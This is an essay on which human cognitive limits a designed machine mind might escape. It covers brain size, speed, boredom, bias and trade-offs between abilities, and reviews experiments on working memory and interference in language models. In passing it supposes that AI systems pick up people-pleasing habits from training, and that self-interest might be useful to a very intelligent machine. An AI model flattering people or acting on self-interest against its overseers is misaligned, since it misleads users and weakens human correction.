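A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. By Carlsmith's figures, each neuron has between a thousand and ten thousand connections, so a single firing can reflect a great many signals, whereas one circuit on a chip does only a little arithmetic in a cycle. The brain is also very energy-efficient, running on about 20 watts. Genewein and colleagues concede that analog computation, which works with continuous quantities instead of digits, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. The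 energy limit lapses for a machine because its owners can supply more power, and it may well need more than a brain does.

Every intermediate form on the way to a better brain also had to survive and reproduce. In *A theory of why evolution is a slow process*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011, Minsky imagined a gene active in both the heart and the brain. A mutation that makes the heart pump better will probably make some part of the brain a little worse, because natural selection has already brought the gene close to the best compromise. Evolution can get around such conflicts, for instance by copying a gene and changing only the copy, but this takes a long time. A designer can change one part of a machine without affecting the rest if the parts are separate enough, and the intermediate versions don't have to survive in the wild.

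### Applying the test

The table applies the test to eight limits. The last column is a judgement of how likely a machine is to escape each one.

| Limit | Likely cause in people | Does the cause hold for a machine? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Food, the birth canal and the skull | No, though chips and power cost money | High |
| Speed | Slow nerve cells, made of the only materials evolution had | No | High for raw speed, moderate for useful thought |
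| Learning rate | Slow intake of information, no way to copy knowledge, and perhaps the difficulty of learning itself | Partly, because any learner needs enough evidence | Moderate |
| Lifespan | Bodies wear out, and selection favours descendants over long life | No, because software can move to new hardware | High for survival, low for staying adaptable |
| Fatigue | Scarce energy and the unknown functions of sleep | Scarce energy need not, but the rest might | Moderate |
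| Boredom | It probably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce | Not in its human form, but any agent must know when to give up | Moderate |
| Communication bandwidth | Slow speech and reading, with no direct link between brains | No | High, though the change may not be all gain |
| Reasoning biases | Mental shortcuts, an unfamiliar modern world and social motives | The need for shortcuts does, while the rest depends on design and training | Low |

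Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, which mainly concern size, speed, learning, lifespan, communication and working memory. The human limit on working memory is harder to explain than the others. Machines would pull further ahead of people in all these areas as computers improved. The list does not include boredom and bias, which depend on how a mind is organised, so more computing power would not necessarily remove them.

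In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala calculates that a mind just 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month each year. But chips at the time were improving mainly by doing more things at once, which does not speed up a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the last. Extra processors might instead let a mind follow more trains of thought, or take more into account when making a decision.

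People learn slowly partly because nobody can copy what another person knows. Sotala notes that it takes two or three decades to raise and train a productive adult, and cites an estimate that bringing up a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Copying a trained digital mind requires only the hardware to run the copy. Sharing separate pieces of experience would be harder. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of what another system did may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. They also stress that any learner can get only so much out of a given amount of data, so a machine without this human limit could still need plenty of evidence.

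A digital mind could outlast any computer it runs on, but it might not stay useful. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". He expects ems to become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that after a few centuries of subjective experience they could no longer compete with younger ones. If inflexibility comes from learning itself, a machine that is not a copy of a brain could become inflexible too. Its owners could restore an earlier copy, but that copy would lack everything the mind had learned since.

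Fatigue and boredom seem easy to remove. Sotala suggests saving an emulated mind while it is rested and motivated, then deleting it when it tires and restarting from the saved copy. A mind built some other way might never need boredom. Bostrom and Sandberg list boredom among the unpleasant feelings that may have been essential to our ancestors' survival but now make us less happy, so removing it passes their test for people. A machine without boredom would still need some way to notice that its work was getting nowhere. Changing a mind's motives is also risky, because the mind may come to believe it has reached its goals when it hasn't. In Sotala's example, an emulated person removes the stress of friends dying by creating a delusion that they are still alive, and may then not want to be cured.

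People can think far more than they can say. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues report, suggests that this limit forces people to build rich models of the world and of one another, because only then can a few words convey much. The cause of the limit clearly doesn't apply to machines, but the limit may have had this useful side effect. A machine that could send and receive almost everything might never need to form such abstractions, or might form very different ones. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues think it unclear whether that is enough.

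Sotala also expects copies of one mind to be able to cooperate perfectly, since they could share a goal and have no interest in their own survival. John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubts this is so simple, because some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine. Faster communication would let copies exchange more information but would not by itself give them the same interests.

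Biases are the hardest limits to judge because they have several causes. When people are asked how much a company will grow in five years, they tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has been growing, and may ignore reasons for the growth to stop. More intelligent people are less prone to some biases, such as overconfidence, which Sotala takes as a sign that limited computing power causes at least part of the problem. A machine with more computing power could check more of its guesses, but no finite mind can check everything. Other biases may have been socially useful, as when people who expect to succeed find it easier to win allies. An AI system would have no such history, though it could still learn similar habits from human writing, or from training that rewards it for pleasing people.

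### Abilities that cost other abilities

Considering limits one at a time may be a mistake. John Tooby (2015), who helped found evolutionary psychology, argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He reasons that the world contains vastly more structure than any brain or computer can hold, so a mind has to discard nearly all of it. A program for reading facial expressions keeps what matters about faces, which makes it useless for predicting where a falling rock will land. Tooby therefore expects no master algorithm for general intelligence. He thinks a mind becomes more intelligent by collecting and connecting many specialized programs, which he calls "idiot savants".

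Connecting the mind's specialists is difficult. The mind needs to know which specialist to trust with which problem, how to translate between them, and which should win when they disagree. Tooby once got halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada and found that his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep moving to safety. Natural selection worked on these problems by testing whole animals over a very long time. A designer that removed one human weakness might disrupt how the specialists work together, or lose a strength that depended on the weakness.

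This is a good reason for caution, but it does not rule out a better mind. Tooby agrees that adding specialized programs expands what a mind does well and reduces, but never eliminates, what it does badly. He also thinks evolution has explored only a tiny part of the range of possible programs. In a brain, every new program needs space and food. A machine with spare capacity could add one and keep the others.

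Tooby's claim that adding more neurons or transistors will not produce general intelligence has held up worst. Language models learn by a fairly general procedure, and making them larger has greatly improved them. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI, including mathematical proofs and a 500,000-line program rewritten in another programming language in under two weeks. General-purpose language models did much of this work. Training may create specialized mechanisms inside the network, as a defender of Tooby could argue, but engineers did not have to design them one by one.

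The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a broader objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium). He denies that intelligence is a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. Kelly also holds that every design involves tradeoffs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can beat people at lifting, running and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly argues that human minds are also specialised, for survival on this planet, and that we have no evidence that the limit of intelligence is far above us.

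Kelly rightly says that "smarter" covers many separate abilities, but we can still call one mind better than another, without a single scale, if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Kelly's own list of possible minds begins with one like ours that is "just faster in answering". That mind gives up no human ability for its speed. It might cost more to run, but Kelly's argument depends on tradeoffs between abilities, not between ability and money. The list also includes a mind that can imagine a greater mind but cannot make one, and another that can make a greater mind and nothing beyond that. These possibilities count against an endless series of improvements more than against a first one.

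Whether a tradeoff survives in a machine depends on what causes it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person with more brain area for abstract reasoning might have less for smell or navigation. A larger machine could have room for all three. Our ancestors were easily distracted because they had to watch for predators, but an office worker has to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. A larger machine would still have to balance focus against alertness, although two copies could divide the job, with one reading while the other kept watch.

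Some traits are opposites by definition. The website AISafety.info argued that the process that improves an AI's intelligence could also improve its courage and determination, and a commenter objected that more courage means less of its opposite. Another commenter agreed that a mind cannot have the maximum of both courage and caution, but thought it could probably still improve on people in both. It might do so by judging better when to take a risk. The tradeoffs that Tooby and Kelly describe mean that a successor would probably be worse than people at a few things, but they do not show that it would be worse at the things we now do badly.

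### Taking a tangled mind apart

Even if a human limit serves no purpose, a designer may be unable to remove it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that brains will still be poorly understood when people learn to emulate them, so only a limited set of useful tweaks to an emulation would be possible.

Hanson gave a fuller argument in his Overcoming Bias post *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?*. Each cell in an animal's body still has its own outer barrier, sensors and manufacturing equipment, much as if it lived alone. This is very wasteful, but the parts of a cell fit together so well that for half a billion years evolution has made large animals out of many small cells instead of finding a new design. Human minds might last for a similar reason, because their parts have also adapted to each other over a very long time, and finding something equally good but very different could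 require an enormous search.

The small size of the skull may explain why the parts of the human mind are so entangled. Programmers usually add a feature by writing new code and keeping it fairly separate from the rest. In Overcoming Bias' *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson argues that evolution had no spare room for this and had to keep reworking what was already there. The result was better integrated than ordinary software, but much harder to break into useful pieces. Hanson therefore thinks human-like minds could remain competitive for a long time in work such as management and law, where each task depends on many others.

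Such a future would remove some limits of human hardware but keep the limits of the human mind's design. Hanson's ems can run a thousand times faster than people, and their owners can copy them at will, but each keeps the mental habits of the person it came from. Most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people, which makes the average worker far more capable without removing any limit that all human minds share.

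Commenters on the post about cells disagreed over how much searching a designer could do. One thought that even a small fraction of current effort would soon catch up with what past designers had found, since the economy will produce far more in the next century than in all of history. Another expected designers to be strongly tempted, at least early on, to keep using old systems that work. Both could be right about different periods, and a designer that could run many experiments with few resources would have less reason to keep the old system.

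Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while AI systems that learn from data have come much closer to human ability than he expected. But these systems are tangled too. A neural network's abilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers that no programmer chose and that researchers can only partly interpret. A designer that understood such a network no better than we do would have trouble removing one bad habit without changing anything else.

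In Overcoming Bias' *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson also predicted that programs written by other programs would be even more modular than human code, less well organised, and quicker to decay as people adapted them to new uses. A commenter familiar with programs that generate code from a database's layout agreed, saying that programmers regenerate this code when the layout changes. An AI designer might likewise build minds that are easy to take apart but poorly integrated, and keep replacing them. But Hanson assumed that the program writing the code was itself modular, which a neural network is not, so his prediction may not apply to one.

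In Scientific American's *Present imperfect*, an article about language, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls the human solution to language a "kluge", an engineer's word for something clumsy that gets the job done. Vision has been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, but language has had only a few hundred thousand. It had to rely on the memory primate brains already had, which finds things by context, whereas a computer can go straight to the location where it stored an item. Marcus attributes this mismatch between language and memory to "evolutionary inertia", which fits the explanation that evolution could not reach, or had not yet reached, a better design.

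This is evidence against assuming that every human limit is an unavoidable side effect of some strength. Memory is a mixed example, though, because finding things by context is useful when you don't know exactly what you are looking for. Language models do something similar when they pick out the parts of a text that are relevant to the next word. Engineers adopted that method even though computers could already retrieve data by location, so a designer might keep memory that works by context and add an exact store.

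Hanson sees the human mind as carefully integrated and Marcus sees it as clumsily put together, but both give reasons to expect trouble in changing a human brain piece by piece. Those reasons matter less to a designer that starts afresh. Marcus's view is encouraging for such a designer because a makeshift design leaves more to improve, while Hanson's implies that just matching the old design could take a very long search.

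Sotala cautioned that several advantages of digital minds, including freedom from bias, new mental modules and the transfer of skills, depend to differing degrees on minds being easy to understand and modify. Faster hardware and copying a whole mind do not require this. If general intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it might be difficult and slow. Many gains would then be hard to achieve, because better software can matter more than better hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, for example, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning problem, with better hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

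A designer could partly make up for poor understanding by experiment. Sotala imagines a mind that makes thousands or millions of copies of itself, changes each in a different way, tests them for a long time and deletes those that are no better. AI developers already train networks with different designs and compare the results, without fully understanding any of them. A designer could drop a limit this way without finding and removing the part responsible. But the designer would still have to choose the tests, and might not think to test for a use of the limit that nobody had noticed. For example, a mind that never got bored could do well on every test that lasted a day and then spend a year on a hopeless task.

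## Is a small working memory a defect or a help?

Limits on food supply and the size of the birth canal help explain why human brains are no bigger. They are a weaker explanation for why a person can hold only three or four chunks in mind at once, because the same brain has room for a lifetime of faces, words and places. A designer could remove this limit by adding memory chips if it comes from a shortage of nerve cells or energy, but not if it comes from the way any mind has to represent things in order to learn well. The limit might even help people learn, in which case removing it could do harm.

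*Working Memory and Working Attention* (Beaman 2010) explains that psychologists use "working memory" for several different things. In one well-known model it is a set of stores for sounds and images, and the store for speech sounds loses its contents within about two seconds unless the person silently repeats them. In another it is the focus of attention, which holds about four items. When the phrase first appeared in 1960, it meant, more loosely, the place where someone keeps a plan while carrying it out, which could be a sheet of paper. By that definition, people can expand their working memory as much as they like by writing things down. But someone who has written down twenty measurements still has to compare them a few at a time, so the limits on storing items and on using them together may be separate and have separate causes.

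Beaman points out that a machine's memory determines which problems it can solve at all. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and nowhere to write cannot check whether the brackets match in every formula, however long, because it can count only so many open ones. But a more capable mind does not always have a better memory. In one experiment that Beaman cites, chimpanzees recalled the positions of digits better than college students did.

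### Why the capacity might be small

One explanation for the small size of working memory is that holding things in mind uses scarce resources. In an influential version of this view, people can hold a few items precisely or more items vaguely, and the energy the brain spends on them may set the overall limit. This explanation would not apply to a machine. Frankland, Webb and colleagues, in *No Coincidence, George*, doubt that scarcity explains everything. People keep enormous amounts in long-term memory, and it is unclear why a shortage of resources would produce the similar limits that Miller noticed in unrelated tasks.

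Items in memory can also interfere with each other. Someone who uses the same car park every day may walk to yesterday's space, even though today's is also in memory. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) describes it as competition between accumulated memories during recall. In retroactive interference, a new memory overwrites an older one that has not yet settled. A bigger store would help prevent overwriting, but it would do little for the driver, because it would also hold more old parking spaces to confuse with today's.

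Frankland, the Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues try to explain why interference is so hard to avoid. A mind that represented every possible thing with a completely separate pattern of activity, or code, would never mix two things up. But it would need an impossible number of codes, and nothing it learned about one thing would carry over to another. Human minds seem to reuse codes in two ways. They represent a new thing by combining the codes for familiar parts, such as a colour and a shape, and they give similar things similar codes. Because the codes for red and orange overlap, a person who learns that red berries are poisonous will also be wary of orange ones.

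Reusing codes greatly reduces how much a mind has to learn. A mind that can recognise 20 colours, 20 shapes and 20 positions needs only 60 codes if it reuses them across combinations. With a separate code for each combination, it would need 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, and would have to learn them one by one.

Reusing codes causes problems when there are several things to keep track of. Suppose a screen shows a blue square and a red circle. The codes for blue, red, square and circle become active, but a blue circle and a red square would activate the same four. The mind must therefore also record which colour goes with which shape, which researchers call binding. Two colours and two shapes can pair up in two ways, three of each in six ways, four in 24, and seven in 5,040. A mind with a dedicated code for "blue square" would avoid this problem, but it would have no code for the first blue triangle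 it saw. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) concludes, conversely, that a system that makes binding mistakes must be reusing its codes.

Binding does not completely solve the problem, because similar codes are still easy to confuse. Frankland and colleagues simulated a world of items with two features, each with 256 possible values, and gave a program a way to keep each item's two features together. They tested whether the program could pick which of two items was closer to a new one, which measures generalisation, and whether it could identify an item in a set from one of its features. When different values had sharply distinct codes, the program could identify one item out of 256, which takes 8 bits. As the researchers made the codes of similar values overlap more, identification converged on an upper limit of about 3 bits, enough to pick one item out of eight,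 whatever the size of the set.

The trade-off depends on noise, meaning small random errors in processing. With exact calculation, a mind could use codes that barely overlapped and still detect the faint similarities between them, so it would do well on both tests. But very little noise is enough to prevent this. An earlier version of the simulation had no deliberate noise, yet the trade-off still appeared because the computer rounded its numbers, and it weakened when precision was higher. Frankland and colleagues say no achievable precision would remove it, though they left the full analysis for a later version of the paper.

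### The trade-off in numbers

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for this trade-off. In the simplest case, a mind treats two things as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other, and cannot judge greater distances. Let *b* be the share of all possible things within this distance of a given one.

Suppose the mind holds *n* items and has to say which of them it is now seeing. The right item always counts as similar. Each of the others also counts as similar with probability *b*, and the mind guesses among all the items that do. It is right with probability

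(1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ) / (*n* × *b*).

To generalise, the mind must judge which of two items is closer to something new. It answers correctly if exactly one of them lies within range, and otherwise guesses. When things are spread evenly, its success rate is ½ + *b* − *b*². The table shows both results for three values of *b*.

| Share of things that count as similar (*b*) | Picks the closer of two | Identifies one of 2 | Identifies one of 4 | Identifies one of 8 | Identifies one of 100 |
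|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 97% | 63% |

The mind in the top row generalises as well as this simple kind of mind can, but it identifies the right item out of eight only a quarter of the time. The mind in the bottom row rarely confuses eight items, but it generalises barely better than a coin toss. With many items, the accuracy of identifying the right one is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so doubling the number of items roughly halves it.

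Nurisso and colleagues found the same tension in a network that classifies images. They trained it on photographs of birds, partly to tell species apart and partly to identify which of two species was more closely related to a third. Giving the second task more weight made the network better at it but worse at telling species apart.

A designer could object to some of the assumptions. The formulas give each item a single undivided code, so they do not cover the case of the blue square and the red circle. They also use one value of *b* for every purpose, whereas a mind with enough room could keep a coarse set of codes for generalising and a sharp set for telling things apart. Frankland and colleagues also hold the length of the codes fixed in their comparisons, and they accept that longer codes could make up for some of the confusion. If they are right about the cause, a machine that reuses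 its codes has a limit of this kind, though not necessarily at the same number of items as humans. That number would depend on how long its codes were, how much they overlapped and how noisy its processing was.

### Machines that can see the whole list

Language models are a good place to look for such a limit because all the text in their context window remains available to them. Most are transformers, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to give every earlier word a weight, then takes a weighted average of what those words contain. If a transformer still performs poorly with many items in its context window, a lack of storage cannot be the reason.

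In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) trained a transformer to keep track of symbols. They gave it full access to everything it had already seen and changed only how many symbols it had to maintain at once. The task became harder to learn as that number grew. They suggest that human working memory may also be small because a larger one is hard to learn to manage, regardless of any shortage of nerve cells.

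Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked inside existing models to see where they go wrong on the N-back task, a test psychologists use on people. The subject sees a stream of letters and says, for each one, whether it matches the letter *N* places earlier. In the stream K, T, R, K, the last letter is a match if *N* is 3. People get worse as *N* rises, and they often mistake lures, letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position, for true matches.

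So did all 15 language models that Gong tested, which ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Gong measured sensitivity, a score that is zero for guessing and rises as a model better distinguishes matches from non-matches. The median score fell from 2.57 at *N* = 1 to 0.91 at *N* = 4 and 0.52 at *N* = 6. At *N* = 2, the typical model accepted 79% of the lures next to the correct position, but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

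The errors had two likely causes. Attention might have been too diffuse to pick out the right letter, or it might have picked out the right letter while the content of other letters leaked into the decision. Gong's evidence favours leakage. When models missed a real match, the parts that did most of the looking back were aimed away from the right letter in only 16% of cases in the 2-back task and 7% in the 3-back task. A simple classifier could also tell matches from lures almost perfectly from the models' internal activity, so the information was present, but the models' own answers barely separated the two.

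Gong then sharpened the models' attention, which raised the sensitivity score by a median of only 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of each irrelevant letter, while leaving the correct one alone, raised it by 0.60. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the 3-back score rose from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the 2.42 it scored without help on the easier 2-back task. This is strong evidence that interference is the cause. The erasure is not yet a practical remedy, because Gong's program had to know which letter mattered before it could erase the others.

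A much smaller network did better than any of the general-purpose models. Gong trained transformers with just two layers on only the N-back task, and the best versions scored above 6 at every *N* from 1 to 6, with no decline. So attention does not make the limit unavoidable. The result is consistent with the idea that interference comes from generality, since a network with a single task can use codes that suit it perfectly. It is also consistent with the general-purpose models never having practised the task. But Sathe and colleagues found a limit even in a network they had trained on the task they tested, so practice may not always be enough.

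Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairings a model can keep track of. Each trial listed people and their assigned tasks, added some distracting text, and then asked for one person's task. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. But in a broader test, one older family of models stayed between three and six pairs even though its largest member had 29 times as many parameters as its smallest. The median was 3 pairs for models with older training methods and 16 for those with modern ones, although the test stopped at 24. In the smaller set of models, the researchers could not detect an effect of training method once they allowed for size,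 so it is unclear how much size and training method each contribute.

A longer context window does not necessarily give a model a larger working memory. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a long stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art", and asked for the latest entry in each. Each category received between 3 and 400 entries, so the longest streams held 18,400. Although the latest entry was easy to find, accuracy fell steadily with each doubling of the number of earlier entries, and most errors were old values. Most medium-sized models fell from perfect accuracy to zero by 400 updates per category, while the largest stayed fairly accurate. Models with more parameters better resisted interference from earlier entries, but a longer context window made no significant difference. In a separate test that kept the input length constant, more interference still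 lowered accuracy.

Unlike the models' recall, people's recall under this kind of interference gets worse at first and then levels off, which Wang and Sun attribute to an ability to detach outdated values before storing new ones. Telling the models to ignore the earlier entries hardly helped. On this test, models with far larger memories than ours lacked a skill that comes with our smaller memory.

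*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that, contrary to expectation, a model could still tell very similar facts apart as their number grew, as long as they fitted in the context window. Each fact had a unique identifier, which may have worked much like a dedicated code. A designer might gain a lot just by labelling what a mind stores.

None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026. Gong needed models that could be inspected and altered, and the largest was small by current standards. Wang and Sun tested commercial models from 2025 or earlier. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test of 20 models from the same period. The best followed 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions, far more than a person could hold in mind. Some of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were almost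 flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly. These results are better evidence of how interference arises than of how much the newest models can handle. Larger models generally resisted interference better, so the newest ones probably do too.

### Looking at one thing at a time

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, allow a more direct test of the blue square and red circle example. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) first checked whether one such model reuses the same codes for colours and shapes across different combinations. They compared its internal activity for coloured letters with two idealised patterns. If the model reuses codes, its activity for a red L should partly resemble its activity for a red T and for a green L. If each combination has its own code, it should resemble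 neither. The model's activity correlated at 0.93 with the shared-code pattern and 0.63 with the separate-code pattern.

When the model then searched a crowded image for a target such as a green T, its attention went mostly to wrong objects that shared the target's colour or shape, as the reuse explanation predicts.

People avoid such mistakes by looking at objects one at a time. The researchers trained one model to do something similar, writing down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, and another to answer immediately. Both learned to count up to ten objects. On images with 11 to 15, the model that listed the objects still counted well, while the other's accuracy dropped to zero for the larger counts. The model that answered immediately had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only on images like those in its training.

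Pointing removed the binding errors but kept the shared codes, so the model could still generalise, though it needed extra steps. So far the method has required specially prepared training examples for each kind of task, and both models still had trouble counting things in real photographs. Even so, it suggests to designers that a mind can reuse its codes and deal with many objects, as long as it doesn't have to do so all at once.

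### Starting small

Some researchers have argued that a small memory helps a learner. The psychologist Elissa Newport made this case for language in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990). People who begin a language in early childhood usually end up with better grammar than those who begin as adults, although adults have better memories. Newport suggested that children do well partly because they take in only small pieces of what they hear. An adult may memorise a whole phrase, while a child notices the word endings and other parts that make it up.

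Jeffrey Elman found evidence that a small working memory can help learning in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993). He trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences contained clauses inside other clauses, so a verb might have to agree with a noun several words back. The network failed when it began with the full language and a full memory. It succeeded when Elman wiped its memory after every three or four words at first, then gradually lengthened the interval. It also succeeded when it started with simple sentences.

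Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not confirm the benefit of starting small. In *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence* (1999), they reported that similar networks learned well from the full language with no initial restriction. As they made the artificial language more like English by adding rules about meaning, such as which nouns can sensibly go with which verbs, starting small became a handicap. Meaning gives a learner clues that connect distant words, and a learner with a short memory misses them.

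The idea has again had some success with modern networks. Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, restricted a language model's memory early in training and gradually relaxed the restriction. The model did better on grammar tests than models with no restriction or a constant one. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction in transformer language models*, made language models' memory of earlier words fade. The models became better at predicting text and at grammar, but worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

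Both teams trained their models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears than to what a commercial model is trained on. A fading memory makes a learner concentrate on nearby words, which are usually the most informative, and a useful built-in tendency like this (an inductive bias) helps most when examples are scarce. The large commercial models learned grammar without it. Elman, and later Mita and colleagues, restricted memory early in training, when it helped, and then lifted the restriction. A designer could do the same, so even if a small memory does help beginners, that is no reason to build an adult mind that can hold only four things.

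### Seven berries or twenty-eight

Yaakov Kareev made a statistical argument for a small working memory in *Seven (Indeed, Plus or Minus Two) and the Detection of Correlations* (2000). People often use the few cases they can keep in mind to judge whether two things go together. Kareev showed that, when a relationship is strong, samples of about seven are especially likely to make it look stronger than it is. People with small working memories should therefore notice strong relationships early.

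As a simplified example, suppose the rule that blue berries are sweet and red ones sour holds for 80% of berries. If someone remembers seven berries, there is a 58% chance that at least six fit the rule. Six out of seven is more than 80%, so the remembered sample exaggerates the pattern more often than not.

Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in *Capacity Limitations and the Detection of Correlations* (2005) that Kareev had counted successful detections without giving due weight to false alarms. If colour had nothing to do with taste, at least six berries out of seven would still fit the rule by chance about 6% of the time. Someone who remembers 28 berries, and believes the rule if at least 19 fit it, would do better on both measures, detecting the real relationship 96% of the time and seeing one that isn't there only 4% of the time.

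Kareev defended the effect in a reply. A person who would much rather imagine a pattern than miss one might do well with few cases, but someone with a large memory can serve the same preference by setting a lower standard of evidence. A mind that remembers 28 berries can also choose to look at only seven of them.

### Narrow channels and new concepts

Neil Lawrence argues that people form abstractions because they can say so little of what they think. This is a different bottleneck from working memory, since it lies in the slow communication between minds. Genewein and colleagues explain that Lawrence measures the gap between thinking and communicating by an "embodiment factor", the ratio of a mind's internal processing capacity to the rate at which information gets in and out. The factor is high for people and low for machines.

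If Lawrence is right, a designer that widened the channel could lose something valuable. That would not justify a small working memory, because a mind could store a great deal internally and still send short messages, which would raise its embodiment factor. Learning also creates some pressure to summarise, because a network's parameters cannot hold every detail of its training data. The trade-off in *Bound by semanticity* suggests a similar pressure, since a learner that has to generalise ends up with codes that blur some distinctions.

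The "abstraction barrier" is more of a threat to a designer. This is the possibility that current AI can recombine human concepts but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it by imagining a model trained on as much text as a modern one, all written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. People got those ideas by observing the world, proposing concepts and testing them over a long time.

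On this account, the problem is what machines learn from, and a smaller memory would not fix it. Learning by interacting with the world might fix it, but would be slow whenever an experiment has to wait for a chemical reaction or a growing organism. A larger memory might even help with this kind of learning, since noticing a new regularity often means comparing observations made far apart. The barrier remains a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that human concepts depend on our holding so few things in mind.

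### What extra storage would fix

Adding storage would remove the most familiar part of the human limit. A computer can keep a million digits without rehearsing them and repeat them exactly. None of the claimed benefits of a small memory gives a designer a good reason to keep such limited storage in a mind that has finished its early learning.

Storage would help much less with using many similar items in a single step. The models in Wang and Sun's test had every entry available and still reported old ones. A designer would have to deal with interference in some other way, and each available method has drawbacks.

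The simplest way to work with a small working memory is to handle items in turn, as the pointing models do. This takes longer, but machines may have time to spare. If each step takes a machine a thousandth as long as it takes a person, working through forty items one after another could look from outside like holding forty items in mind. Speed would help less where the machine has to react at once, or where it has to compare every item with every other, since forty items make 780 pairs and four hundred make 79,800.

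A mind can also form dedicated codes for combinations it meets often, as people do when they learn new chunks. Frankland and colleagues compare this with computing, where a purpose-built chip is fast at one job and a general processor can do any job, but more slowly. Dedicated codes take practice to form and help little with anything new. Longer codes that overlap less would help with new things too, but would need more computing power. Suppressing irrelevant items worked very well in Gong's experiment, but a working mind would first have to identify which items were irrelevant.

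It is less certain that the remaining limit is a consequence of generalising. The bird experiment found the trade-off when researchers deliberately varied what a network learned, and the vision models confused objects as one would expect if they used shared codes. But Gong did not test whether partly erasing the distracting letters made the language models worse at anything else. If a general-purpose model generalised just as well, in the same number of steps, after the interference was removed, the claim that one depends on the other would be largely refuted. Until then, it seems likely that any mind that learns broadly will have some limit on how much it can combine in one step. There is no reason to expect that limit to be four, and it already seems to be higher in larger or better-trained models.

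How far a designer should favour dedicated codes over flexible ones depends partly on how long the successor will use what it learns. Frankland and colleagues describe this as a choice between present and future performance. A mind facing an unfamiliar task can start at once with its flexible, easily confused codes, or it can first practise until it has dedicated ones. Practice delays the first results and is worthwhile only if the task recurs.

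## Would a designed mind still balance near and distant goals?

Practising before starting work means giving up something now to get more later, and people are bad at sticking to such plans. Sotala lists procrastination, boredom and fatigue among the human handicaps that a digital mind could avoid. Whether a designer could leave procrastination out depends on where it comes from and whether the same mental habit is also useful.

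### How the switch happens

Psychologists often describe the way people value delayed rewards as hyperbolic discounting. A reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has a present value of

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where a larger *k* means a more impatient person. Suppose *k* is 0.25 a day, and someone can have 100 now or 120 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 120 is worth 120/1.25, or 96, so they take the 100. If they can instead have 100 in 30 days or 120 in 31, the 100 is worth 100/8.5, or 11.8, and the 120 is worth 120/8.75, or 13.7, so they prefer to wait. When the 100 is exactly one day away, both rewards are worth 80, and after that the 100 is ahead. This person would keep to the plan for 29 days and give it up on the thirtieth.

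Exponential discounting takes off the same percentage for every day of delay, so *V* = *A* × *d*ᴰ, where *d* is the share of value left after one day. The 120 comes a day after the 100, so it is worth 1.2 × *d* times as much, however far away both rewards are. The agent therefore never reverses its choice. It waits at every distance if *d* is 0.9, which makes the ratio 1.08, and takes the 100 at every distance if *d* is 0.8, which makes the ratio 0.96. But with *d* at 0.8, a reward 30 days away keeps only about 0.12% of its value, compared with 11.8% for the hyperbolic discounter.

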